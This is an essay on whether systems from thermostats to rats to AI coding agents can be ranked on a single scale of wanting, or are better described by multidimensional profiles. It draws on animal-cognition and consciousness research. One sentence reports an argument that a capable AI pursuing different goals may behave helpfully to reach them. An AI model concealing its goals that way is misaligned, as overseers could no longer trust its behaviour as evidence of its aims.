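# Capacity Profiles versus Linear Scales for Judging What Machines and Animals Want

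## What it means to want something and to rank systems by it

Capacity profiles and linear scales are two ways of comparing animals and machines by how far they pursue goals and want things. A linear scale, or *ladder*, places every system on a single line, often with reflex at the bottom and foresight at the top, so any system ranks above, below or equal to any other. A *profile* rates a system on several dimensions, such as how far ahead it plans or how readily it gives up an activity whose reward has lost its value, and keeps the ratings separate. Both methods have defenders in research on animal minds, and both now appear in work on artificial intelligence.

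Choosing between a capacity profile and a linear scale is hardest when the systems have little in common. For example, we might ask which of a thermostat, a hungry rat pressing a lever for food, and an AI agent several hours into a software task want anything, and whether any of them wants more than the others.

It is easy to talk as though a thermostat wants a warm room, and Dennett (1981) does so deliberately in *True Believers*. His thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes that the room is warm enough, though he admits that it is a degenerate case. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that an engineer can instead say that a switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and can explain why without mentioning a goal such as keeping the room near 68.

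In an outcome devaluation experiment, researchers teach a rat that pressing a lever brings food, then make the food unattractive to it and watch whether it keeps pressing. Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson considers a rat that keeps pressing to be acting from habit. Dickinson sets two conditions for goal-directed action: the behavior must depend on whether the outcome is still a goal for the animal, and the animal must be able to learn which action brings the reward. He argues that rats meet both, although Okasha thinks the requirement for causal learning is too strict.

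The AI agent is a large language model, a program trained on text, together with software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, describes coding agents that built a playable first-person shooter with a storyline and sound, through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing over several days without human intervention. Whether such a system wants to finish the game is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts, while *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that talk of desires is only a useful way of describing a mechanism.

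The word "more" is also ambiguous. A rat that has missed two meals wants food more than a rat that has just eaten, in the sense that it wants food more strongly. "More" can also mean a greater number of wants. Dennett is willing, for the sake of argument, to grant the thermostat fewer than half a dozen. Or it can mean wants with more specific content. Dennett's example is a diner who asks for a two-egg mushroom omelet, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and he doubts that any creature without language could want something so specific. "More" can also mean more persistently, as in 70 rounds of work on one game. Finally, it might mean that one system is a clearer case of wanting than another. These senses may rank the thermostat, the rat and the agent differently.

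### Purposiveness, agency, competence and wanting

Part of the trouble is that ordinary talk of wanting runs four different things together.

*Purposive behaviour* is behaviour that tends towards some end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. The idea owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which made it one branch of a general classification of behaviour. The paper's standard example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock does not qualify because its movement tends towards no final condition, even though its makers had a purpose in building it and its hands move in an orderly way. A marble in a bowl is a harder case, because it also settles at the bottom and returns there after a nudge. Okasha doubts that any definition based only on such behaviour has excluded the marble while keeping the cases that biologists care about.

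*Agency* belongs to a whole system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. A process can be purposive without being an agent. For example, the human body holds the water content of blood at about 90 per cent, can reach that level from different starting points, and compensates for disturbances, but nobody would call the regulating process an agent. Okasha notes that if the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, one can equally say that this is the swallow's goal in flying south, but that goals biologists attribute to internal processes do not generally transfer to the organism. A person whose kidneys are holding water at the right level, for instance, need not be aiming at anything.

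Researchers disagree about how much agency requires. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* counts even bacteria as minimal agents because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, although they do not seem to be intelligent. Many philosophers reserve the word for beings that act for reasons. AI researchers use it more loosely, often without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, as Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. We can therefore infer very little about what a system wants from the label "AI agent."

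*Competence* is success at tasks of a given kind and difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, provides a useful measure for software work. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that duration. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the duration at which the predicted chance is one half. An agent built on GPT-5, a model released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

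On the tasks it always failed, the system showed agency without competence, at least in the thin sense of "agent" that AI researchers use. It had the same tools and worked through many steps in the same way as on the tasks it completed.

Horizons have grown a great deal since then, and by 2026 the best measured ones exceeded ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). In May of that year METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent keeps going. METR cautions against confusing the two, since agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster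 than people do. Hours of running are therefore weak evidence of an agent's competence and, by themselves, even weaker evidence of what it wants. A horizon does not guarantee dependable work either, since *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that horizons at 80 per cent reliability are several times shorter than those at 50 per cent.

*Wanting*, or desire, is a state of the system itself that favours some outcome and helps drive its behaviour. Theories of desire differ on what else is required, but even this minimal description separates wanting from competence. A pocket calculator is extremely good at arithmetic, and its user may want the right answer, but Dung argues that there is no point in crediting the calculator itself with the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it continuously seeks out or maintains.

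Someone can also want something without being able to get it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. A thirsty patient would still want the drink as much as anyone.

Inferring wants from success is risky, even though success is much easier to observe. In an example from Okasha, *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey. Experiments found that the spiders don't plan these routes but pick their direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to scan the ground and plan beforehand. An observer who credited a spider with a plan for reaching its prey would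 have described its success correctly but misidentified the cause.

Inferring goals from behaviour can fail in a more worrying way with AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with quite different goals may behave helpfully to achieve them.

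### Ladders, profiles and dominance

Suppose an investigator has kept these things apart and plans to rank systems by wanting alone. What would the investigator have to accept in order to use a linear scale?

Mathematically, a ladder is a *total order*, or a total preorder if different systems can share a rung. Write x ≥ y for "x ranks at least as high as y". The relation must be complete, so that for any two systems either x ≥ y or y ≥ x (or both, if they tie), and transitive, so that if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. Completeness matters most here because it means that if wanting forms a ladder, "does the rat want more than the coding agent?" has an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett's remark about ascending a scale of complexity, from simple thermostat through sophisticated robot to human being, suggests such a ladder.

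A ladder can rank systems without measuring the distances between them. It can put the rat above the thermostat without implying that the gap is large or small, or that a system halfway between them would have half as much of anything as the rat.

A profile starts from several dimensions. Each one is a respect in which systems vary by degree, and a system's profile is a point in the space that the dimensions make up. Dung's account of agency has five of them. Two are enough to show how the comparison works, so let the first be length of planning and the second be sensitivity to changes in the value of an outcome, each scored from 0 to 3. Imagine three systems:

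- A scores (3,1): it plans far ahead but is slow to respond when an outcome loses its value.
- B scores (1,3): it plans only a little way ahead but responds at once.
- C scores (3,3).

One system *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. C dominates A because they score the same on planning and C scores higher on sensitivity to value. C also dominates B because it scores higher on planning and the same on sensitivity. But A and B cannot be ranked, because A scores higher on planning, B scores higher on sensitivity, and dominance has no rule for weighing one lead against the other. An ordering that can leave pairs unranked is a *partial order*. Dominance is still a strict ordering, because if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z, and no two systems can dominate each other.

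Two systems can be unranked without being equal. Suppose A improves slightly on its weaker dimension, sensitivity to value, and moves to (3,2). The new A dominates the old one, so if the old A had been equal to B, the new A would rank above B too. It does not dominate B, because B, at (1,3), is still ahead on sensitivity to value. On a linear scale, by contrast, any improvement, however small, breaks a tie.

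Someone who needs a full ranking can turn each profile into a *composite score*, a single number computed by a weighting rule. With equal weights, A and B get 4 points each and C gets 6. If planning counts double, A beats B by 7 to 5, and if sensitivity to value counts double instead, B beats A by the same margin. C comes first under any positive weights, but the order of A and B depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose and defend.

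Adding up scores also assumes that the numbers measure more than order. If the top score for sensitivity to value were 10 instead of 3, B's total under equal weights would rise from 4 to 11, while A's would stay at 4. Dominance doesn't depend on this assumption, because changing the numbers doesn't affect which system dominates as long as the order on each dimension stays the same.

Sometimes it is impossible to rank every case even on a single dimension. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) gives the example of assessors who score people partly on their letters of reference. Having no letters is worse than having supportive ones and better than having clearly damning ones, but the assessors have no basis for ranking it above or below the grades in between. An investigator faces a similar problem with an animal or machine that nobody has tested on some dimension. Scoring it zero would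 treat the lack of evidence as a sign that it lacks the capacity.

The rat has at least been tested for sensitivity to value. To give the coding agent a 1 for it, someone would have to lower the value of an outcome the agent was working towards and see what it did. Without that test, it would be natural to treat the agent as A, the long-range planner, and the rat as B, but this would be a guess. Uneven profiles are certainly possible, and *Just aware enough* (2026) makes this point about awareness in artificial systems, which may be sophisticated on one dimension and minimal on others. That possibility is a reason to test each dimension.

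One system can still rank higher than another when agency is described with profiles. Dung allows two readings of "system A has higher agency than system B". The speaker may mean a particular dimension, which it is then better to name. Taken literally, the statement is true if A dominates B. Dung gives up the assumption that it always makes sense to ask which system has more agency.

Extending this from agency to wanting raises three questions. The first is which dimensions matter for wanting. Long-range planning may make a system better at getting what it wants without making it want anything more, in which case a high planning score would belong in a profile of competence. The second is whether a profile can show that a system wants something, or only describe how it wants once that is settled on other grounds. The third is what people lose when they give up a single ranking. An ethics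 committee that can protect only one of two animals still has to choose, and it may face a pair like A and B.

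## The case for a single scale of purposiveness

A single scale would make the ethics committee's choice easier. Purposive behaviour is a natural basis for one, because an observer can describe it without settling what goes on inside the system. The 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues is a good candidate, although they did not present it as a scale.

### The 1943 classification

The classification starts by defining behaviour very broadly, as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings that is detectable from outside. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that by this definition a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. Four distinctions then narrow the definition.

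Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which controls the energy of its flight but takes it from outside.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and begin their defence with voluntary action. They regard purpose in this case as a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation, because a person who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose and not a sequence of muscle contractions.

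Some purposeful behaviour involves feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way, so that the remaining error controls what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog gets no such correction, because the strike is probably over before a signal could travel from its eyes to its brain and on to its muscles. A machine that cannot detect light also gets no correction when someone aims it at a lamp.

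Finally, feedback behaviour may be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. The cat's prediction is first-order, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. The paper suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

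Each class lies inside the one before it. Predictive behaviour is a kind of feedback behaviour, feedback behaviour is a kind of purposeful behaviour, and purposeful behaviour is a kind of active behaviour. Anything on a higher rung therefore has whatever the lower rungs require. This nesting is the best argument for a ladder, and we can state it in terms of profiles. Treat the four distinctions as four dimensions and score each one 0 or 1. If the dimensions could vary freely there would be 16 possible profiles, and dominance would leave many pairs of them unranked. Nesting allows only five:

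- (0,0,0,0): a thrown stone
- (1,0,0,0): a clock, which runs on its own stored energy but towards no goal
- (1,1,0,0): a snake's strike
- (1,1,1,0): an amoeba following a source
- (1,1,1,1): a cat chasing a mouse

Each profile dominates all the ones listed before it, so any two can be ranked without choosing weights. The orders of prediction then continue the series upwards. Someone who defends a single scale can therefore agree that purposive behaviour has several dimensions, but they need to show that nothing scores on a later dimension without scoring on all the earlier ones.

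The stone-thrower is hard to place on a single scale. Once the stone has left the hand, no signal from the target can correct it. By the paper's definitions, that looks like prediction without feedback, or (1,1,0,1), a profile the classification doesn't include. It also can't be ranked against the amoeba's (1,1,1,0), which has feedback but no prediction. Watching the target until the moment of release doesn't seem to count as feedback, because the snake presumably watches the frog until it strikes, and the paper classes the strike as behaviour without feedback.

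Even where the nesting holds, the order can be surprising. A snake's strike ranks below an amoeba's creeping, because the amoeba corrects its course as it goes. This is partly because the classification sorts acts, not animals. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a bloodhound on a trail is not predicting anything, because smell gives it only spatial information. But the same dog might well head off a rabbit it can see. To rank animals, we would need a further rule, perhaps that each animal takes the rank of its highest-ranking act.

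The coding agent is harder to place on the scale than the dog. The paper's definition of predictive behaviour requires an object to distinguish time and at least one dimension of space, but a program that edits files does not pursue anything through space. Someone would have to decide what counts as a path in a software project before asking how many paths the agent can foresee.

Rosenblueth and colleagues claim less for their scheme than a proponent of a single scale might want. They say that each distinction arbitrarily picks out one feature they find interesting, that the criteria are heterogeneous, and that many other classifications are possible. For example, one could first divide behaviour by whether the output is proportional to the input. They chose their scheme partly because it singles out prediction.

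### Persistence, plasticity and directing fields

A single scale could also measure some quantity that every purposive system has to some degree. The biologist Daniel McShea works with two properties that earlier philosophers identified. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course toward a goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the ability to find such a course from different starting points. In Duke University's *Teleology*, an introduction to his work, McShea proposes that both properties have the same physical explanation, which is that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo, for instance, moves within the sound spreading from its target ship. The sound can guide the torpedo to the ship from different starting points and turn it back when it strays.

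McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, apply this idea very widely. Their examples include a dung beetle that uses the Milky Way as a reference to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile. They also accept that a ball rolling around in a bowl, which moves within a gravitational field, is goal-directed to a small degree. Okasha's marble, a problem for many definitions, therefore fits their account, near the bottom of a continuum that runs up to human wanting. When somebody sets out to post a letter and stops to talk to a neighbour before walking on, the desire to post it is present throughout. McShea and Babcock suggest that this desire is literally a field, perhaps of neural activation, surrounding the mechanisms that produce thought and movement. They call this speculative and acknowledge that nothing in neurobiology yet supports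 or contradicts it.

They offer two measures for ordering systems along their continuum. Vertical complexity is the number of levels nested inside one another, and horizontal complexity is the number of different kinds of part, including separate systems working side by side. The beetle scores far higher than the ball on both. But these measures would not rank a system with one very deep hierarchy against a system with many shallow ones, so a shared architecture does not guarantee a single scale.

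Persistence and plasticity are easier to measure than fields. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move from the same place would do so. An entity that always moves closer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. For plasticity they plot the length of the route against the distance at the start and fit a line. If its slope is S, each extra unit of starting distance adds S units of travel, and plasticity is

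Q = 1/S

so an entity that always goes straight to its goal scores 1.

Lee and McShea tried these measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person who moved one finger over a metal plate to find a heat source underneath. In one stretch of the bacteria's channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went towards the higher concentration. Chance would give 50 per cent, so persistence was only 0.045. Between one and two units from the heat source, 89 of the person's 136 moves were good. About 38 per cent would have been good by chance, so persistence was 0.44. But the bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea put the finishing line, compared with 0.18 for the person.

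The two tasks had so little in common that Lee and McShea warn against reading this as a real case of two systems that dominance cannot rank, although it looks like one. The person could feel the heat only from about four units away, on average, and had to search blindly until then, which made the routes longer. The plasticity figures for the bacteria cover only the small share that reached the finishing line during the recording, although Lee and McShea doubt that this distorted the slope.

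Persistence and plasticity don't always go together. Lee and McShea imagine a person who always has the goal in mind but approaches it in tiny, inefficient zigzags, and another who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a burst of perfectly aimed progress. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a composite of these two properties and possibly others.

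Two components can still form a single scale if they always rise and fall together, or if someone supplies a rule for weighting them. Lee and McShea offer no such rule, and their results give little reason to expect the components to move together. Even persistence alone does not give each entity a single score, since the person's persistence fell from 0.44 close to the heat source to 0.09 at eight to nine units away. The measures also require the investigator to know where the goal is, and Lee and McShea think they would be hard to apply to internal goals such as human desires.

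*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a single number for AI systems, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It applies to causal models and to Markov decision processes, which are a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. The number depends on a known utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, or on a class of such functions. It can therefore rank systems on a single scale only after someone has chosen which goals count. A chess program might score higher than a navigation program if the utility function rewards winning games, and lower if it rewards reaching a destination.

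McShea's earlier paper *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that does nothing but logic will never want anything. The argument goes back to David Hume. McShea illustrates it on the Duke University page with a bear charging a purely logical being in the woods. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because it does not follow from this that the being should care.

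The being in the woods might be very good at prediction, which is at the top of the 1943 classification, and still have no purposes. If McShea is right, higher orders of prediction are not evidence that a system wants anything.

On this view, a machine can want things only if the part that generates its behaviour sits inside a larger field that directs it. *Machine wanting* allows that software might simulate this containment on an ordinary computer, but gives reasons to think goal-direction works better when the containment is physical. If so, machines that want things may need a new kind of hardware. All of this depends on the theory being right about brains, and that claim is still unsupported.

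### A continuum of "wantlike" behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, describe a continuum that does not depend on fields. In *The Road to Wanting*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call behaviour "wantlike" when it steers robustly towards a particular outcome. A rock rolling downhill does not qualify, but it would begin to if it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. McShea's ball in a bowl would presumably fail this test, so the two continua start at different points.

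The first real step on their scale is the thermostat, which can be as simple as a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature and trips a switch. It keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit under a fairly wide range of conditions. But it does not predict, search through possible actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely.

The *Sphex* wasps studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre come next. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

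Yudkowsky and Soares then contrast spiders with beavers, a step up the scale from the wasps. A spider has perhaps fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, and it probably builds webs by following fairly specific instructions. A beaver's brain may have room for a broad goal such as stopping a leak, for subordinate goals such as adding twigs in one place, and for learning that twigs of a certain colour tend to break. They say that they are speculating and are not experts on beavers, and that some insect may be capable of everything they describe.

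They see all this as one progression because more general strategies help an animal overcome a wider range of obstacles. A driver who has learned the map, for example, can plan journeys that a driver who has only memorised one route cannot. They argue that the benefit also comes gradually, since if flexibility only became useful at the human level, a mouse would not have evolved a brain that is so much bigger than a spider's and needs so much more energy. They therefore defend part of the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of creatures with humans at the top. They think it was crude but contained a great deal of truth.

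Generality is a more promising basis for a single scale than prediction alone. But it includes the abilities to update a picture of the world, predict what actions will do, imagine better states, and search for ways to reach them. These abilities form a single scale only if they appear together or in a fixed order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could search through possible chess moves far beyond anything a beaver could plan, but it could not control a room's temperature. Its rank depends on whether the scale measures depth of search or range of problems.

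### Branching descent and the ranking of designs

The Great Chain of Being derives from Aristotle, and some psychologists were still using a version of it in the 1960s. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes how M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of learning problem. Bitterman classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones. Pigeons were fishlike only on the visual version of one of the problems. Bitterman described the results as a pattern that emerges "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

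Hodos and Campbell replied in 1969 that there is no such scale to ascend. Living species are at the tips of a branching tree, and none of them is higher or lower on it than any other. The rat is not descended from the goldfish or the pigeon, so a row of such animals cannot show how intelligence evolved. Macphail considers the criticism justified. (Birch, Schnell and Clayton later objected to levels of animal consciousness as well, on different grounds.)

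The evolutionary tree rules out reading a ladder as a history, but it doesn't change Bitterman's pattern. The pigeons were ratlike on every problem where the turtles were, and that would be a ranking of performance whatever the animals' ancestry. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends rankings of this sort, arguing that animals can belong to higher or lower *grades* of behaviour regardless of how closely they are related. In one such scheme, the psychologists Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla rank animals by how flexible their behaviour is and place all primates on the top level. Greenberg proposes splitting that level into primates without language, apes that use language, and humans.

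Campbell and Hodos objected that scientists could not agree on what this kind of evolutionary progress meant. Greenberg prefers to define it as increasing complexity, and he quotes an argument by Saunders and Ho that complexity is relatively easy to observe and so gives "a practicable partial ordering of species". But a partial ordering may leave some species unranked relative to each other, so it is not enough to establish a single linear scale.

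According to Macphail, intelligence would evolve in grades only if each new mental device depended on all the earlier ones and the same progression occurred in every lineage. The grades would then be nested in fact and not just by definition. Even without such nesting, one species might solve every problem that another can and more, and Macphail thinks it would then be reasonable to call the first more intelligent. But this ranks only those two species, and in other pairs each might solve problems that the other cannot. Experiments had not demonstrated any difference in intellect among nonhuman vertebrates, so Macphail's own ranking has only two levels, with humans above all other vertebrates because of language.

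Defenders of a single scale can ignore evolutionary descent when they rank machines, since nobody who ranks a coding agent above a thermostat thinks that one evolved from the other. An engineer could rank control systems by whether they use feedback and then by whether they also predict, and the branching tree of life would be no objection to that ranking.

But an engineer who ranks designs this way knows which parts are in them. Nobody puts the capacities into a trained system one by one, and we cannot tell from the nesting of the definitions whether they are all there or in what order they arose. A language model learns to predict text before anyone connects it to tools. It may be able to write a sensible plan for a long task even though it cannot take the first step or notice that the step has failed. Someone who sees a cat intercept a mouse can be fairly confident that the cat can also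 correct its course, but an equally impressive plan from a language model does not justify the same confidence. If abilities rose together across many AI models, that would be some evidence for a single scale, but only if the tests covered simple abilities as well as advanced ones.

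## Profiles instead of levels in research on animal consciousness

The idea of giving each species a profile grew out of an argument about single scales in consciousness research. Doctors have long ranked patients by *level of consciousness*, from coma at the bottom to ordinary wakefulness at the top, with deep and light sleep in between. Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which ranks patients by their behaviour. A doctor rates eye opening, speech and movement separately and adds up the ratings, so two patients can get the same total from different ratings.

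Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen objected to the idea of levels in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). They argued that *global states* differ in several respects, some of which a single scale has to ignore. A global state is a person's overall conscious condition, such as being awake, dreaming or minimally conscious after a brain injury. Hansen (2024), in *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, describes two kinds of difference that researchers have proposed. States can differ in content, as when someone who is wide awake takes in details of an object that a drowsy person misses. They can also differ in function, meaning what the person can think and do in that state.

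People sometimes describe the effects of psychedelic drugs as a higher state of consciousness. Bayne and Carter (2018) reject that description in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state* because the drugs affect different aspects of consciousness in fundamentally different ways. They also seriously impair some of the capacities associated with being conscious. A person on LSD therefore has no obvious place above or below a sober person on the doctors' scale.

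These comparisons are all between humans. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) extend the argument to healthy animals of different species. They expect these species to differ from one another even more than patients do. They call an animal conscious if it has subjective experiences of the world and its own body, and they propose five dimensions along which such experiences vary.

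### Five dimensions

*Perceptual richness* is the level of detail in which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings. To study it, researchers first need to know which stimuli the animal perceives consciously. One line of evidence comes from monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex that were trained to report whether a stimulus was present. The monkeys reported nothing in one part of their visual field, but they could still use information about a stimulus there when they had to choose between options. People with blindsight, who have similar damage, do the same and say they see nothing. So if damage to a brain region produces blindsight for a stimulus, a healthy monkey probably sees that stimulus consciously.

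*Evaluative richness* is how fine-grained an animal's experiences of good and bad are. In one experiment, rats put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter sugar solution, which suggests that they weigh cold and sweetness in a common currency. Experiments on iguanas and hermit crabs gave similar results. But nobody had compared the sophistication of this weighing across species, or worked out how sophisticated it must be to indicate conscious feeling.

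*Unity* is the degree to which an animal's experiences at a given moment belong to a single perspective. Birds are an interesting case because they have nothing like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's cortex. Researchers have trained pigeons to respond to a stimulus seen with one eye and then tested them with the other. The learning carried over if the stimulus was in the lower frontal part of the visual field, which guides pecking. If the stimulus was higher up or to the side, the learning did not seem to carry over in nearly all of the pigeons. It did in a few, and no one knows why.

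*Temporality* is integration across time. Over less than a second, it allows an animal to see leaves move in the wind rather than a series of still pictures. Over longer periods, it includes remembering past experiences and imagining future ones. Ravens offered a choice of objects plan ahead by taking a tool or token they will need later for a task they would never meet in the wild. Other researchers have criticised these results, but Birch and colleagues regard spontaneous planning as a promising sign.

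*Selfhood* is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Its simplest form may be just telling one's own movements apart from outside events, and its most demanding form is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. The mirror-mark test is meant to detect an intermediate form, awareness of one's own body as a lasting object. In a 2019 study, cleaner wrasse that could see a coloured mark on their throats in a mirror scraped their throats much more often than fish with a transparent mark or no mirror. They seemed to be trying to remove a parasite. The finding is controversial, partly because few people expected a fish to pass.

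Birch and colleagues think that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", because any single scale would leave out important ways in which the two differ. Even perceptual richness has no overall score, since it has to be assessed separately for each sense. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones. An octopus's arms are partly independent of its brain, and Birch and colleagues ask whether it might have two or even nine conscious perspectives. If it did, it would be unclear which one to compare with the human's.

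This argument doesn't quite show that the question is senseless. A ranking of countries by population leaves out nearly everything about them and still makes sense, but only because everyone knows it ranks them by population. Someone who calls one animal "more conscious" than another has not said in what respect.

Birch and colleagues sketch possible profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (such as octopuses and cuttlefish), using six dimensions because they treat vision and touch separately. They describe these profiles as conjectures. The profiles rest partly on the idea that experience may be more unified in mammals than in birds, which lack a corpus callosum, and more unified in birds than in cephalopods. The evidence for planning and memory is particularly strong in corvids. If both points hold up and elephants prove worse at planning than crows, the elephant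 will rank higher on unity and the crow on planning, so dominance will not rank one animal above the other.

### How finely to divide

Birch and colleagues set three challenges for their own approach, and the first is choosing the right *grain*, or how finely to divide the dimensions. No set of dimensions could capture every interesting difference between animals, so the choice has to be pragmatic, and any dimension may split further. The richness of vision, for example, has three components: *bandwidth* (how much an animal sees at once), *acuity* (how small a difference it can notice) and *categorisation power* (its ability to sort what it sees into high-level categories).

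Dominance can still settle some comparisons after a split like this. Suppose we score three imaginary species from 0 to 3 on bandwidth, acuity and categorisation, in that order:

- X scores (3,2,2).
- Y scores (2,1,1).
- Z scores (1,3,2).

X beats Y on all three, so Birch and colleagues would say X has richer visual experience overall. X and Z cannot be ranked, because X sees more at once and Z sees finer differences. If real species often differed the way X and Z do, reporting the components separately would be better than using a single dimension.

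Splitting a dimension into parts never lets dominance rank a pair of animals that it couldn't rank before. If each animal is ahead of the other on some dimension, each will still be ahead on something after the split, as long as a better score on the whole requires a better score on at least one part. But a pair that was ranked before may become unranked, so the number of pairs we can rank depends partly on how finely researchers chose to divide the dimensions.

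The dimensions must also be conceptually *distinct*, though they may be correlated. Temporality and selfhood are distinct because we can conceive of an animal that has a continuous stream of experience but no awareness of itself as its subject, and of another that is aware of itself as the subject of disconnected fragments of experience. The two may still well go together, perhaps because an animal needs rich integration over time before it can evolve a higher grade of self-awareness. Birch and colleagues would consider that an interesting discovery, not a problem. If all the dimensions rose together like this, it would also support a linear scale.

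Finally, the dimensions have to allow *informative comparisons*. Birch and colleagues hope for a standard set of tests that would rank species on each dimension, but say that the field does not have one yet.

### Whether an animal is conscious, and what its consciousness is like

Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, build on this work but criticise it for conflating two questions. The *distribution question* is which animals are conscious, and the *quality question* is what a conscious animal's experiences are like. Some of the experiments that Birch and colleagues list bear on only one of these questions.

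In trace conditioning, an animal might learn that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye even though a gap separates the two. People seem to learn this only if they are conscious of the tone, the puff and the gap, so an animal that learns it may well be conscious too. But we learn little from this about what its experience is like. Discrimination learning, in which an animal learns to respond differently to very similar stimuli, can show how detailed an animal's perception is, but this is evidence of detailed experience only if we already accept that the animal perceives consciously.

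Dung and Newen use ten dimensions, in three groups:

- Experience of the world: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, evaluative intensity and unity.
- Experience of oneself: unity, agency (whether actions feel like one's own doing) and ownership (whether body parts feel like one's own).
- Ways of processing information: reasoning, learning and abstraction.

To answer the distribution question, Dung and Newen divide the dimensions into strong and weak indicators of consciousness. The strong indicators are evaluative intensity, both kinds of unity, agency and ownership. The weak ones are perceptual richness, evaluative richness and the three ways of processing information. In their view, clear evidence of one strong indicator is strong evidence that an animal is conscious, and clear evidence of several is compelling. Weak indicators together are significant evidence only if an animal shows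 many of them to a high degree. At least one result of this division is awkward, since they call trace conditioning a good test of whether an animal is conscious but place it under learning, a weak indicator.

For the quality question, they score each dimension 0 (absent), 1 (weak), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong). Their two worked examples are primates and rodents. They score unity at a time and unity across time separately, so each group gets twelve scores instead of ten.

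| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world at a time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the world across time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self at a time | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self across time | 3 | 2 |
| Experience of agency | 3 | 2 |
| Experience of ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
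| Learning | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

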